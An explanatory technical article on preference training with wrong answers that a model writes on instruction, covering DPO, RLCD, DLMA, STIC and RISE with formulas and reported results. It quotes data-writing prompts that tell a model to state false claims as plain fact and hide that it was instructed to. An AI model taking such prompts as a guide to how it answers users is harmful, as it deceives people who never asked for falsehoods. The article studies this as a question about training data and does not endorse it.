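# Preference training on wrong answers that a model writes on instruction

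## What does it mean for a model to write its own wrong answers for training?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers take two answers to the same prompt and adjust the model to favour the better one. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, in which the better answer is called the chosen answer and the worse one the rejected answer. Developers can collect rejected answers from a model's own failures, or they can instruct a language model to write a bad answer and then train a model (often the same one) to prefer a good answer to it.

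Suppose a developer asks a model which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere. To the bare prompt, meaning the question with nothing added, the model replies that it is nitrogen. The developer then sends the question again with an extra line: "Give a plausible but incorrect answer." This time the model names oxygen and swaps the percentages to match. That reply is an instructed wrong answer. It is false because someone requested a falsehood, and as a response to the request it is a complete success. The developer saves the following record for training:

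| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? |
| Chosen | Nitrogen, at about 78 percent of dry air. Oxygen comes second, at about 21 percent. |
| Rejected | Oxygen, at about 78 percent of dry air. Nitrogen comes second, at about 21 percent. |

The record omits the extra line, so the oxygen answer looks like a reply to an ordinary question. Neither a person reading the file nor an algorithm training on it could detect that anyone had asked for that answer.

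Published methods also leave the added prompts out of the training record. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) generates one answer from a positive prompt plus the question, $a_1 = \pi(p_+, q)$, and another from a negative prompt plus the question, $a_2 = \pi(p_-, q)$. It stores $(q, a_1, a_2)$, without either prompt. In *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large model writes flawed legal reasoning from a question $x$ and an error instruction, and the training record keeps only $x$ and the two answers.

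Deleting the instruction makes sense because users do not ask for wrong answers, so the behaviour worth changing is how the model responds to the bare prompt. Training on a record that kept the instruction would penalise the model for following it, which is probably not what the developer wants. But with the instruction deleted, training treats the rejected oxygen answer as something the model might say in response to the bare prompt, although the model wrote it when told to give a wrong answer.

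### From a comparison to a training signal

A preference pair contains a ranking, while training needs a number to push up or down. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, bridge the gap in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$. If two answers to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability of someone preferring the first is

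$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would not change the preferences.

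Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a stand-in for it. This is the reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs in the data. On the atmosphere pair, this loss shrinks as the nitrogen answer's score pulls ahead of the oxygen answer's.

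Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ when the prompt is $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing. Without this penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained to score, or repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

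This works, but it is laborious and often unstable. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues found. They start from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

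$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{where } \rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between them. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning:

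$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

The ratio $\rho$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the nitrogen answer and halves that of the oxygen answer. The quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Further changes in the same directions lower the loss further.

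This formula has no term for truth, so the rejected answer is whatever text is in that field. Every probability in it is also conditional on $x$, the bare prompt. The loss therefore depends on how likely the model is to write the oxygen sentence in reply to the plain question, which may already be close to zero for a model that knows about nitrogen. The model may be quite likely to write that sentence when told to be wrong, but that probability isn't in the formula.

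*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. A developer can therefore split $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples, or use bad answers that have no matching good answer. The loss draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

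### Where rejected answers come from

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people judge which is better. The rejected answer is often a sampled mistake, an error the model made while trying to answer well. Many pipelines have since replaced the people with automatic scoring. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per prompt from the model itself and had an LLM judge (a language model that rates answers) score them, mostly for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest scorer became the chosen answer and the lowest the rejected one. They discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to prefer answers of a certain length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used a stricter version of this procedure for its DPO baseline. It sampled ten answers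 per prompt, checked the facts in each automatically, and kept a pair only if the two answers differed by more than 0.1 in factual precision and by no more than a tenth in length. It dropped prompts with no such pair, which left 3,700 pairs.

The rejected answers can also come from a weaker model. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers and small Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models wrote the rejected ones. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known Intel dataset with the same design, in which GPT-4 supplies the chosen answers and LLaMA-13B the rejected ones. Nobody has to compare individual answers if the developer is willing to rank them by which model wrote them. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by the origin of their answers and treats this kind of labelling as a separate category.

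People can write the answers too. Some early preference data paired texts by two different humans, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs on following constraints such as length that were built and labelled by hand. For safety, the team first used refusals written by people as chosen answers. The model gave those texts very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The team then switched to refusals that the model itself wrote under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), and reports that these side effects did not appear. This case shows that the origin of a text can matter as well as its content. It does not show that instructed wrong answers work equally well, because the instruction was used to produce good answers, in one model and for one kind of reply.

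The usual terms for this are on-policy and off-policy, but the literature defines them in two ways, and an instructed wrong answer can meet one definition but not the other. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls data on-policy if the model in training, or a recent version of it, generated them. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) calls an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some tiny probability in response to the prompt at hand. A model's own sampled mistake meets both definitions. The oxygen answer meets the first because the model wrote it, but may well fail the second because the model wrote it in response to a different prompt. The second definition is more useful because the DPO loss contains only probabilities given the bare prompt. An answer is therefore on-policy if the model in training would itself give it in response to the bare prompt.

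*CroCo* (2026) offers some evidence that the difference matters in practice. It tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, EuroLLM-9B, on pairs built from the model's own answers, and the model improved in 10 of 14 settings. When it repeated the procedure with data from a different model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and results were often flat or slightly negative. The swap replaced both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm an off-policy rejected answer does by itself.

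### The appeal of asking for errors

In *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the model in training rewrites a correct answer so that it contains a mistake, a procedure known as error injection. The edited version goes straight into the data as a negative example. Wrong answers written on instruction require no annotators, and the paper points out that they also remove the need for a scoring model.

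This method also removes the need to label the answers afterwards. In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), the answer to the positive prompt is automatically treated as preferred, with no later scoring by people or machines. This is attractive because the labels in ordinary preference data can be doubtful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to check five popular open datasets. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of that disagreement must be the reward model's error, though a second reward model gave broadly similar results, and some comes from pairs whose two answers are nearly the same. Rao and colleagues describe a related problem with sampling. One model's four attempts at a question can all be about equally good, which makes the choice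 of rejected answer close to arbitrary.

However, instructing a model to answer wrongly does not guarantee that an answer labeled wrong is wrong. A weak model may misread the instruction or give a correct answer by accident. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their negative prompt does not always yield the worse answer, so they add a scoring step.

Perhaps the strongest reason to have a model write wrong answers on instruction is that the developer can control the kind of error. Sampling ordinary answers yields only the mistakes the model happens to make. Rao and colleagues instead choose among factual or calculation errors, faulty logic and fabrication, and can match the choice to a weakness they want to fix. Li and colleagues study the failures of a small model, turn each into a general instruction, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period, and apply the instructions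 to new legal questions. Applying $K$ instructions to each question gives $K$ training pairs per question, and the supply of errors no longer depends on how often the small model fails.

Djuhera and colleagues note that the developers of most frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs, so it is unknown how much the leading companies rely on any of this. The published experiments mostly use much smaller open models. Li and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Rao and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion.

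### What is in dispute

The method's value depends partly on how hard the invented errors are to catch compared with natural ones. Swapping nitrogen and oxygen makes an obvious mistake, and a capable model shouldn't need preference training to reject it. But invented errors can also be subtler than natural ones. *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a medical question, whether induction chemotherapy has a role in managing a cancer of the upper throat. The sampled wrong answer is that it has no role. The fabricated one is that it reduces the risk of metastasis in early-stage patients, which a non-specialist could easily believe.

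It is also unclear what a model learns from such pairs. It could lower its loss on the atmosphere pair by becoming more confident about nitrogen. Across thousands of pairs, it could lower its loss just as much by detecting a trait common in answers written to be wrong, such as an unusually confident tone or a missing qualification, and making that trait less likely. A trait that separates chosen from rejected answers without being what makes them right or wrong is called a shortcut feature. Developers can filter for known shortcut features such as length, but not for ones that nobody has noticed.

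The remaining dispute concerns honesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) includes a data-writing prompt that requires the model to state a false claim as plain fact, without hedging or correction, and never hint that it had instructions. Answering such a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any lasting effect has to come from training on the answer. In a preference pair, the false answer is the rejected one, and training steers the model away from it. A developer could also train a model to imitate the same text, for instance to make it better at writing wrong answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether either use changes how truthful the model is with people who never asked it for a falsehood.

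## How does a model produce both answers from two opposed prompts?

The most direct method is to give a model the same question twice, once with a phrase prompting a good answer and once with a phrase prompting a bad one. The best-known version is RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). Yang and colleagues developed it on LLaMA, Meta's open models of early 2023, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model only continues text, so to get a reply, a developer writes out a conversation between a human and an assistant and stops right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. RLCD puts the good or bad phrase inside that marker.

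1. Take a conversation that ends with a human's request. The harmlessness and helpfulness experiments each started from slightly more than 40,000 of these.
2. Make two copies. Add "(harmless response)" to the assistant's marker in one and "(harmful response)" in the other.
3. Let the model continue both copies.
4. File the two replies under the original conversation, with the reply to the "harmless" copy as the chosen answer. Nobody compares them.
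5. Train a reward model on the pairs, starting from the same raw model.
6. Use PPO to train the raw model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

The last two steps are ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences. RLCD changes only where the pairs come from.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation and then wants to make an insulting claim about a person. Under the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B replied that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while under the negative prompt it told the user to go ahead. When the researchers instead sampled two replies from the unmodified conversation, both helped with the insult, so neither was clearly better. An AI judge still gave the second a 58 percent chance of being better, which was further from 50 percent than its scores for most pairs.

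Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two must otherwise look as similar as possible, because any other difference between them can carry over into the answers. If the positive prompt were a courteous paragraph and the negative one a curt order, the chosen answers might also be longer and more polite, and the reward model could learn to favor length and politeness instead of harmlessness. The researchers saw a mild case of this when the trained model soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts.

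RLCD advises developers to worry more about the second rule than the first, since small hints in the prompt were enough to produce a contrast. This advice rests mostly on argument, though. RLCD's own prompts for story outlines match only loosely (one promises interesting twists and turns, its opposite a very generic outline). Liu and colleagues, who reused RLCD's short phrases, also tried a positive prompt with ten numbered principles against a negative prompt that merely asked for helpful and detailed answers. They report similar effects, even though that pair thoroughly breaks the second rule.

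### Accurate labels in exchange for easy pairs

Suppose harmlessness has a true score from 0 to 10, and two ordinary samples score 6.1 and 5.9. A judge whose estimates are typically off by a point will pick the better one only slightly more than half the time. Opposed prompts might yield answers that score 8 and 3, and a label that prefers the answer from the harmless prompt will almost never be wrong. But a reward model can separate those two answers just by detecting an insult. During reinforcement learning it has to rank replies that may all score around 7, and training on the easy pair helps little with that. In classification terms, pairs with nearly equal answers lie close to the decision boundary, where the correct label flips from one answer to the other.

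Yang and colleagues analyze a simplified model of this trade-off in an appendix. They assume that the true scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge estimates each score with an error whose standard deviation is also 1. The judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt 75 percent of the time. If the true scores differ by at most 0.2, its accuracy falls to 52.8 percent.

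Now let the average scores under the two opposed prompts differ by $\Delta$, and always label the answer to the positive prompt as better. For a pair whose true scores differ by $d$, the bell curves imply that this label is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \sigma(\Delta d).$$

With $\Delta = 3$ and a typical close pair at $d = 0.1$, this gives $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57.4 percent, which matches the paper's simulation. So labels by construction are more accurate than this judge even on hard pairs, and across all pairs they are right about 98 percent of the time. But opposed prompts make hard pairs rare. Only 1.2 percent of opposed-prompt pairs have scores within 0.2 of each other, compared with about 11 percent of same-prompt pairs.

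Real labels were much less accurate than this. The researchers checked them against a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When LLaMA-7B wrote the answers, the labels assigned by construction agreed with the reward model on 54 percent of harmlessness pairs and 68 percent of helpfulness pairs, while an AI judge's labels on ordinary pairs agreed on 44 and 56 percent. With LLaMA-30B, the labels by construction agreed on 60 and 74 percent, and the judge's on 46 and 66 percent. The check is imperfect because the human raters had worked from different instructions. By this measure, the labels by construction were more accurate than a weak judge's, but on harmlessness at 7B they were little better than guessing.

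### Results with the models of 2023

The main comparison was with RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model samples two answers to the same prompt and an LLM judge picks the better one. Every experiment trained LLaMA-7B, using preference data generated by either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. Human raters compared 200 pairs of final outputs per test, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. Each pair of human scores below adds up to nine, so 4.5 is a tie. The GPT-4 scores are win percentages. RLCD's number comes first in each pair.

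| Comparison | Data from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD against RLAIF, human raters | 7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 | 5.97 to 3.03 |
| | 30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.76 to 4.24 |
| RLCD against RLAIF, GPT-4 | 7B | 84.8 to 15.2 | 85.4 to 14.6 | 78.5 to 21.5 |
| | 30B | 60.3 to 39.7 | 47.8 to 52.2 | 35.9 to 64.1 |
| RLCD against the same pairs relabelled by a judge, GPT-4 | 7B | 86.0 to 14.0 | 86.3 to 13.7 | 88.8 to 11.2 |
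| | 30B | 54.6 to 45.4 | 47.3 to 52.7 | 36.4 to 63.6 |

At 7B, RLCD won clearly on every task. At 30B, the human raters saw little difference, and GPT-4 preferred the RLAIF outlines by a wide margin. Length may account for part of the 7B result. On helpfulness prompts, the RLCD model wrote 118 tokens (word fragments) on average, against 35 for the RLAIF model. The extra length was sometimes useful. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF model replied only that he was an American inventor and businessman.

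The negative prompt does seem to matter, because the positive prompt alone cannot explain RLCD's advantage. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the answers to the positive prompts, a method called context distillation. GPT-4 preferred the 7B RLCD model to this one on 90 percent of helpfulness prompts and 70 percent of harmlessness prompts, although the human raters scored harmlessness as a virtual tie. In another test, the researchers gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both of its samples. RLCD still won 81 to 19 on harmlessness, much as it had against ordinary RLAIF.

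The reward models tell a less flattering story. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, RLCD's reward model at 7B agreed with the humans 52.4 percent of the time on harmlessness and 64.4 percent on helpfulness. RLAIF's managed 35.6 and 60.6 percent. A harmlessness score of 52.4 percent is barely better than a coin flip, and RLCD's lead there owes much to how badly its rival did. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" sometimes picks the worse one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. With a few worked examples in the judge's prompt, RLAIF's agreement at 30B rose from 45.7 to 57.0 percent, slightly above RLCD's 55.9. (The policy trained this way tended to give the same empty reply to everything.)

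The relabelling test in the last rows of the table is the most informative because it keeps the answers fixed and changes only the labels. At 7B, replacing the prompt-based labels with a judge's labels made the result much worse. LLaMA-7B could write a worse answer when told to, but couldn't reliably recognise which of the two answers was worse. At 30B, the prompt-based labels still did slightly better on harmlessness, but did slightly worse on helpfulness and lost on outlines by almost two to one.

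### What a stronger judge changes

Current judges are far more capable than LLaMA-30B. The simplified model from the appendix gives a rough idea of what should follow. If $s$ is the size of the judge's error relative to the spread of the answers, the judge's accuracy on same-prompt pairs works out to

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(s).$$

When $s$ is 1, accuracy is 75 percent, as before. Lowering $s$ to 0.25, an illustrative value, raises accuracy to 92 percent overall and about 61 percent on the close pairs. The judge is then more accurate than the opposed prompts on close pairs, and ordinary sampling produces roughly nine times as many of these pairs as the opposed prompts do.

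But a more capable model is also better at writing bad answers on request, so labels by construction improve too. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, repeated the comparison with PaLM 2-L, a much stronger Google model, as both writer and judge. They trained reward models from four small base models on three datasets, with and without human-labelled data mixed in. In every case, the reward models trained on RLCD's pairs predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on RLAIF's. For one small model, Gemini-Nano-1, accuracy on a general chat dataset was 73.4 percent with RLCD's pairs and 62.9 percent with RLAIF's.

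The same experiments include West-of-N, which samples a pool of answers and has an automatic scorer select the best and the worst. It reached 73.0 percent, and RLCD stayed ahead of it throughout, though often by less than a point. Much of RLAIF's deficit therefore seems to come from pairs whose answers were too similar, a problem that selection can fix without prompting the model for a bad answer.

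Recent recipes with judges select pairs whose answers differ widely in quality, such as the best-and-worst pairs in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) requires a gap of at least two points between the judge's scores and takes rejected answers only from the TeleChat models, which yielded 98,273 pairs. These developers still give up the hardest pairs, those with close scores, even though they have a capable judge. Some developers also still label answers by how they were produced. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters writes the chosen answer in each reasoning pair, and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected answer. Neither model is told to do badly, and the developers leave the rejected answers unfiltered.

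So a good judge removes RLCD's original justification, which was that the available models could write a better and a worse answer but not recognise which was which. For tasks a judge can assess reliably, sampling several answers and keeping the best and worst is probably the better default, because the rejected answer comes from a model's ordinary attempt to answer well. Opposed prompts keep an advantage where ordinary samples are all about equally good, since choosing among them can't produce a clear contrast. Repeating the relabelling test with a 2026 judge would show how large that advantage still is.

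### Bad answers against a written guideline

A single word such as "unhelpful" doesn't specify what makes an answer bad. Shen and colleagues use a more detailed prompt. They first sample an ordinary answer and choose whether the second should be better or worse. They then give the model the first answer and a written list of quality aspects, such as relevance and completeness, and prompt it to write a second answer that improves or worsens the first on some of them. In one example, the model worsens the coverage and accuracy of a summary of an online post. Prompting for a worse answer in this way is close to error injection, except that the list contains general qualities rather than a specific mistake to make.

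Replacing the guideline's definitions of the aspects with general words like "good" and "bad" lowered a reward model's accuracy on a question-answering dataset from 68.0 to 63.7 percent. Skipping the judge's check of the finished pairs lowered accuracy by only about half a point on the same dataset and made no difference on a summarization dataset. This is further evidence that a strong model usually does produce the worse answer when asked.

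The paper also gives a formula for what opposed prompts do to the data. Let $y_1$ be the answer to the positive instruction $I_+$ and $y_2$ the answer to the negative instruction $I_-$. Leaving aside terms for the labels, training on RLCD's pairs is equivalent to training on ordinary pairs in which each pair has the weight

$$w = \frac{\Pr(y_1 \mid x, I_+)}{\Pr(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, I_-)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

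If the instructions changed nothing, $w$ would be 1. If the negative instruction makes an answer a thousand times more likely than the bare prompt does, while the chosen answer is equally likely either way, that pair counts a thousand times as much as it would in ordinary data. The guideline method changes the prompt for only one of the two answers, and its median weight was closer to 1 than RLCD's. It needs about 30 percent more tokens because the second prompt contains the whole first answer.

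### Scoring a pair with the prompts that produced it

Liu and colleagues use the opposed prompts a second time, to check the labels. Their method is called DLMA, for direct large model alignment. After generating $a_1$ from the positive prompt and $a_2$ from the negative one, it computes how likely the model finds each answer under each prompt:

$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}.$$

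For illustration, suppose $a_1$ has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −55 under the negative one, so the first term is 15. If $a_2$ has −50 and −45, the second term is −5, and $R$ is 15 − (−5) = 20. A large positive $R$ means that each answer fits its own prompt much better than the opposite one. A negative $R$ suggests that the answers are reversed.

DLMA then trains with a modified DPO loss:

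$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(q,a_1) - \beta\log\rho(q,a_2) - \beta_1 R\Big)\Big],$$

with $R$ capped at 40 in either direction, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.2$. In plain DPO, the quantity inside $\sigma$ starts at zero for every pair. Here a pair with $R = 20$ starts at −4, so training pushes hard to separate the two answers. A pair with $R = -20$ starts at +4, where the loss is already only 0.02 and the push is close to nothing. Training thus largely ignores the suspicious pairs, and nobody has to delete them.

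When the researchers asked Llama2-7B directly which of two answers was better, its choice matched GPT-4's on 55.5 percent of the pairs it had generated. Even Llama2-70B reached only 64.9 percent when asked this way. The sign of $R$, computed from Llama2-7B's probabilities, matched GPT-4's choice on 77.4 percent. Part of this agreement reflects how the pairs were made. Because the two answers came from opposed prompts, $R$ is positive for most pairs, and its sign mostly repeats the label that RLCD would have assigned. The size of $R$ is also informative. GPT-4 preferred the positive-prompt answer in 35 percent of the safety pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80 percent of those above 30. A similar trend appeared for pairs that the model had sampled from the same prompt.

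The score fails on text from other sources. On an existing safety dataset, Llama2-7B's probabilities agreed with GPT-4 only 53.8 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that such texts differ in many ways besides safety, and all of those differences affect the probabilities. DLMA therefore cannot replace a judge for pairs collected elsewhere.

The opposed prompts contributed more to the final model than the scoring did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the full method beat a version that drew both answers from the same prompt by 53 percent to 24, with the rest ties, but it beat a version without the score by only 30 to 17. It also beat a model trained with DPO on the dataset's human-labelled pairs, 45 to 34. Finally, it beat the original Llama2-7B running with the positive prompt, 47 to 18, so training did more than make that prompt permanent, at least as judged by GPT-4.

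### The same idea with images

*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied opposed prompts to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. In its method, STIC, the model describes 6,000 unlabelled photographs. It writes the chosen description of each one from a detailed step-by-step prompt. The rejected description comes, at random, from either a prompt that invites the model to describe imaginary objects or an ordinary prompt with a damaged copy of the image, at low resolution or in distorted colours. For a photograph of a skier in a blue and yellow jacket, the model added two fluffy clouds to the sky when invited to imagine objects, and described the jacket as purple when given the damaged image.

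Neither source involves a request for a false answer. The bad prompt sets a slightly different task, which is to describe what could plausibly be in the scene. The resulting text becomes an error only when the method pairs it with a plain request to describe the photograph. The purple jacket is closer to a sampled mistake, because it came from an attempt to describe what the model was shown.

STIC raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model across seven benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.7 percent. This gain includes the effects of a second stage of training and a step in which the model describes the image before it answers. To measure the effect of the rejected descriptions, the researchers removed them and trained the model to imitate the chosen ones. This raised the score on a science benchmark from 68.9 to 71.8 percent, compared with 75.3 for the full method. Across three benchmarks,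 the full method scored an average of 2.5 points higher than imitation alone. Some of that difference may come from the loss function, because removing the rejected descriptions also meant replacing DPO with plain imitation. The test also does not separate the effect of the imaginary objects from that of the damaged images.

### Prompting only for the good answer

The instruction can also be used to produce the chosen answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* pairs each refusal that the model wrote on instruction with the model's ordinary response to the same request, which becomes the rejected answer. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the model writes the rejected answer on instruction. DPO then lowers the probability of a reply the model was already giving, which corrects the model more directly than penalising harmful text that someone had to request. When a user asks how to create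 a harmful computer virus, the prompted refusal declines to give steps for creating viruses, while the human-written alternative only apologises for being unable to answer.

*Open Character Training* (2025) builds its pairs in a similar way, to give a model a specific personality. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answers with a list of character traits in its system prompt and an opening thought about living up to them. The training data leave out both. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses no rejected answers. Its teacher and student have the same base weights, but only the teacher has the traits in its prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text that the student writes.

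*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve and that the quality of the rejected ones may often matter less. If so, there is reason to put the effort into the chosen answers, and a negative prompt needs to offer something an ordinary weak answer does not, such as the control over the kind of mistake that SeaPO and LegalDrill provide.

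## How does a model turn a good answer into a bad one?

When a model writes two answers from opposed prompts, as in RLCD, it writes each from scratch, so they differ in much more than quality. Error injection can keep most of the wording the same in both answers, and it lets the developer choose where the mistake goes. Another method keeps the same answer but changes the question.

### Small edits to a correct solution

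Small language models often choose the right next step in a maths problem but make a mistake in carrying it out. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify the errors that Alibaba's open model Qwen2-7B made on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. About three quarters were slips such as a miscalculation, a wrong value put into a formula or a missing term. The paper's method, RISE (error-injected self-editing), prompts a model to insert similar slips into its own correct solutions.

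RISE begins with ordinary sampling. The model attempts each of about 9,000 problems five times. Whenever some attempts reach the known answer and others don't, the method keeps one correct and one incorrect solution as a preference pair, so the rejected answer in that pair is a sampled mistake. The same model then goes through the correct solution step by step. A prompt shows it the problem, the solution and the current step, names a change to make, and usually adds "Do not state that errors have been made." Around ten tokens change in each step. For illustration, take a step that adds up the price of five lamps at 40 dollars each and a delivery charge of 15 dollars:

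| Edit | Resulting step |
|---|---|
| None | 5 × 40 + 15 = 215 |
| Replace a number | 5 × 40 + 15 = 225 |
| Swap two terms | 5 × 15 + 40 = 115 |
| Delete a term | 5 × 40 = 200 |

RISE then discards edits that changed too much of the step. It measures the change by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The main threshold was 0.05, presumably as a share of the step's length. Training uses one of the remaining edits per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama 3.1 models, alongside the pairs of full solutions.

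An edited pair contains two versions of a single step, so the loss compares only those:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(s_i^+\mid x, s_{<i}) - \beta\log\rho(s_i^-\mid x, s_{<i})\Big)\Big].$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the correct step, $s_i^-$ is the edited one, and $s_{<i}$ is the correct steps before it. As in ordinary DPO, $\rho$ is the ratio of current to original probability. The model learns which of two next steps to prefer when all the earlier steps are correct. Two full solutions, by contrast, may diverge in the first line and differ in dozens of harmless ways.

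### Why near-identical pairs need an extra term

DPO rewards only the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Both can become less likely, and the loss still falls as long as the rejected one drops faster. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive when this happens. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. One small step of DPO changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

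$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive and the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2$ is 10 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 14. For two very different answers the inner product might be 2. The chosen answer then gains 8 units and the rejected one loses 12. For near-copies it might be 11, in which case the chosen answer loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 3. The gap has widened by 2, so by DPO's measure the model has improved, yet it has become less likely to write the correct step.

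In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens. RISE produces pairs of answers that share many tokens.

When a good answer loses probability, other answers gain it, and some of those can be worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. In a maths step, the equivalent would be a shift in probability from the correct number to a third number, as wrong as the one the model was trained to avoid.

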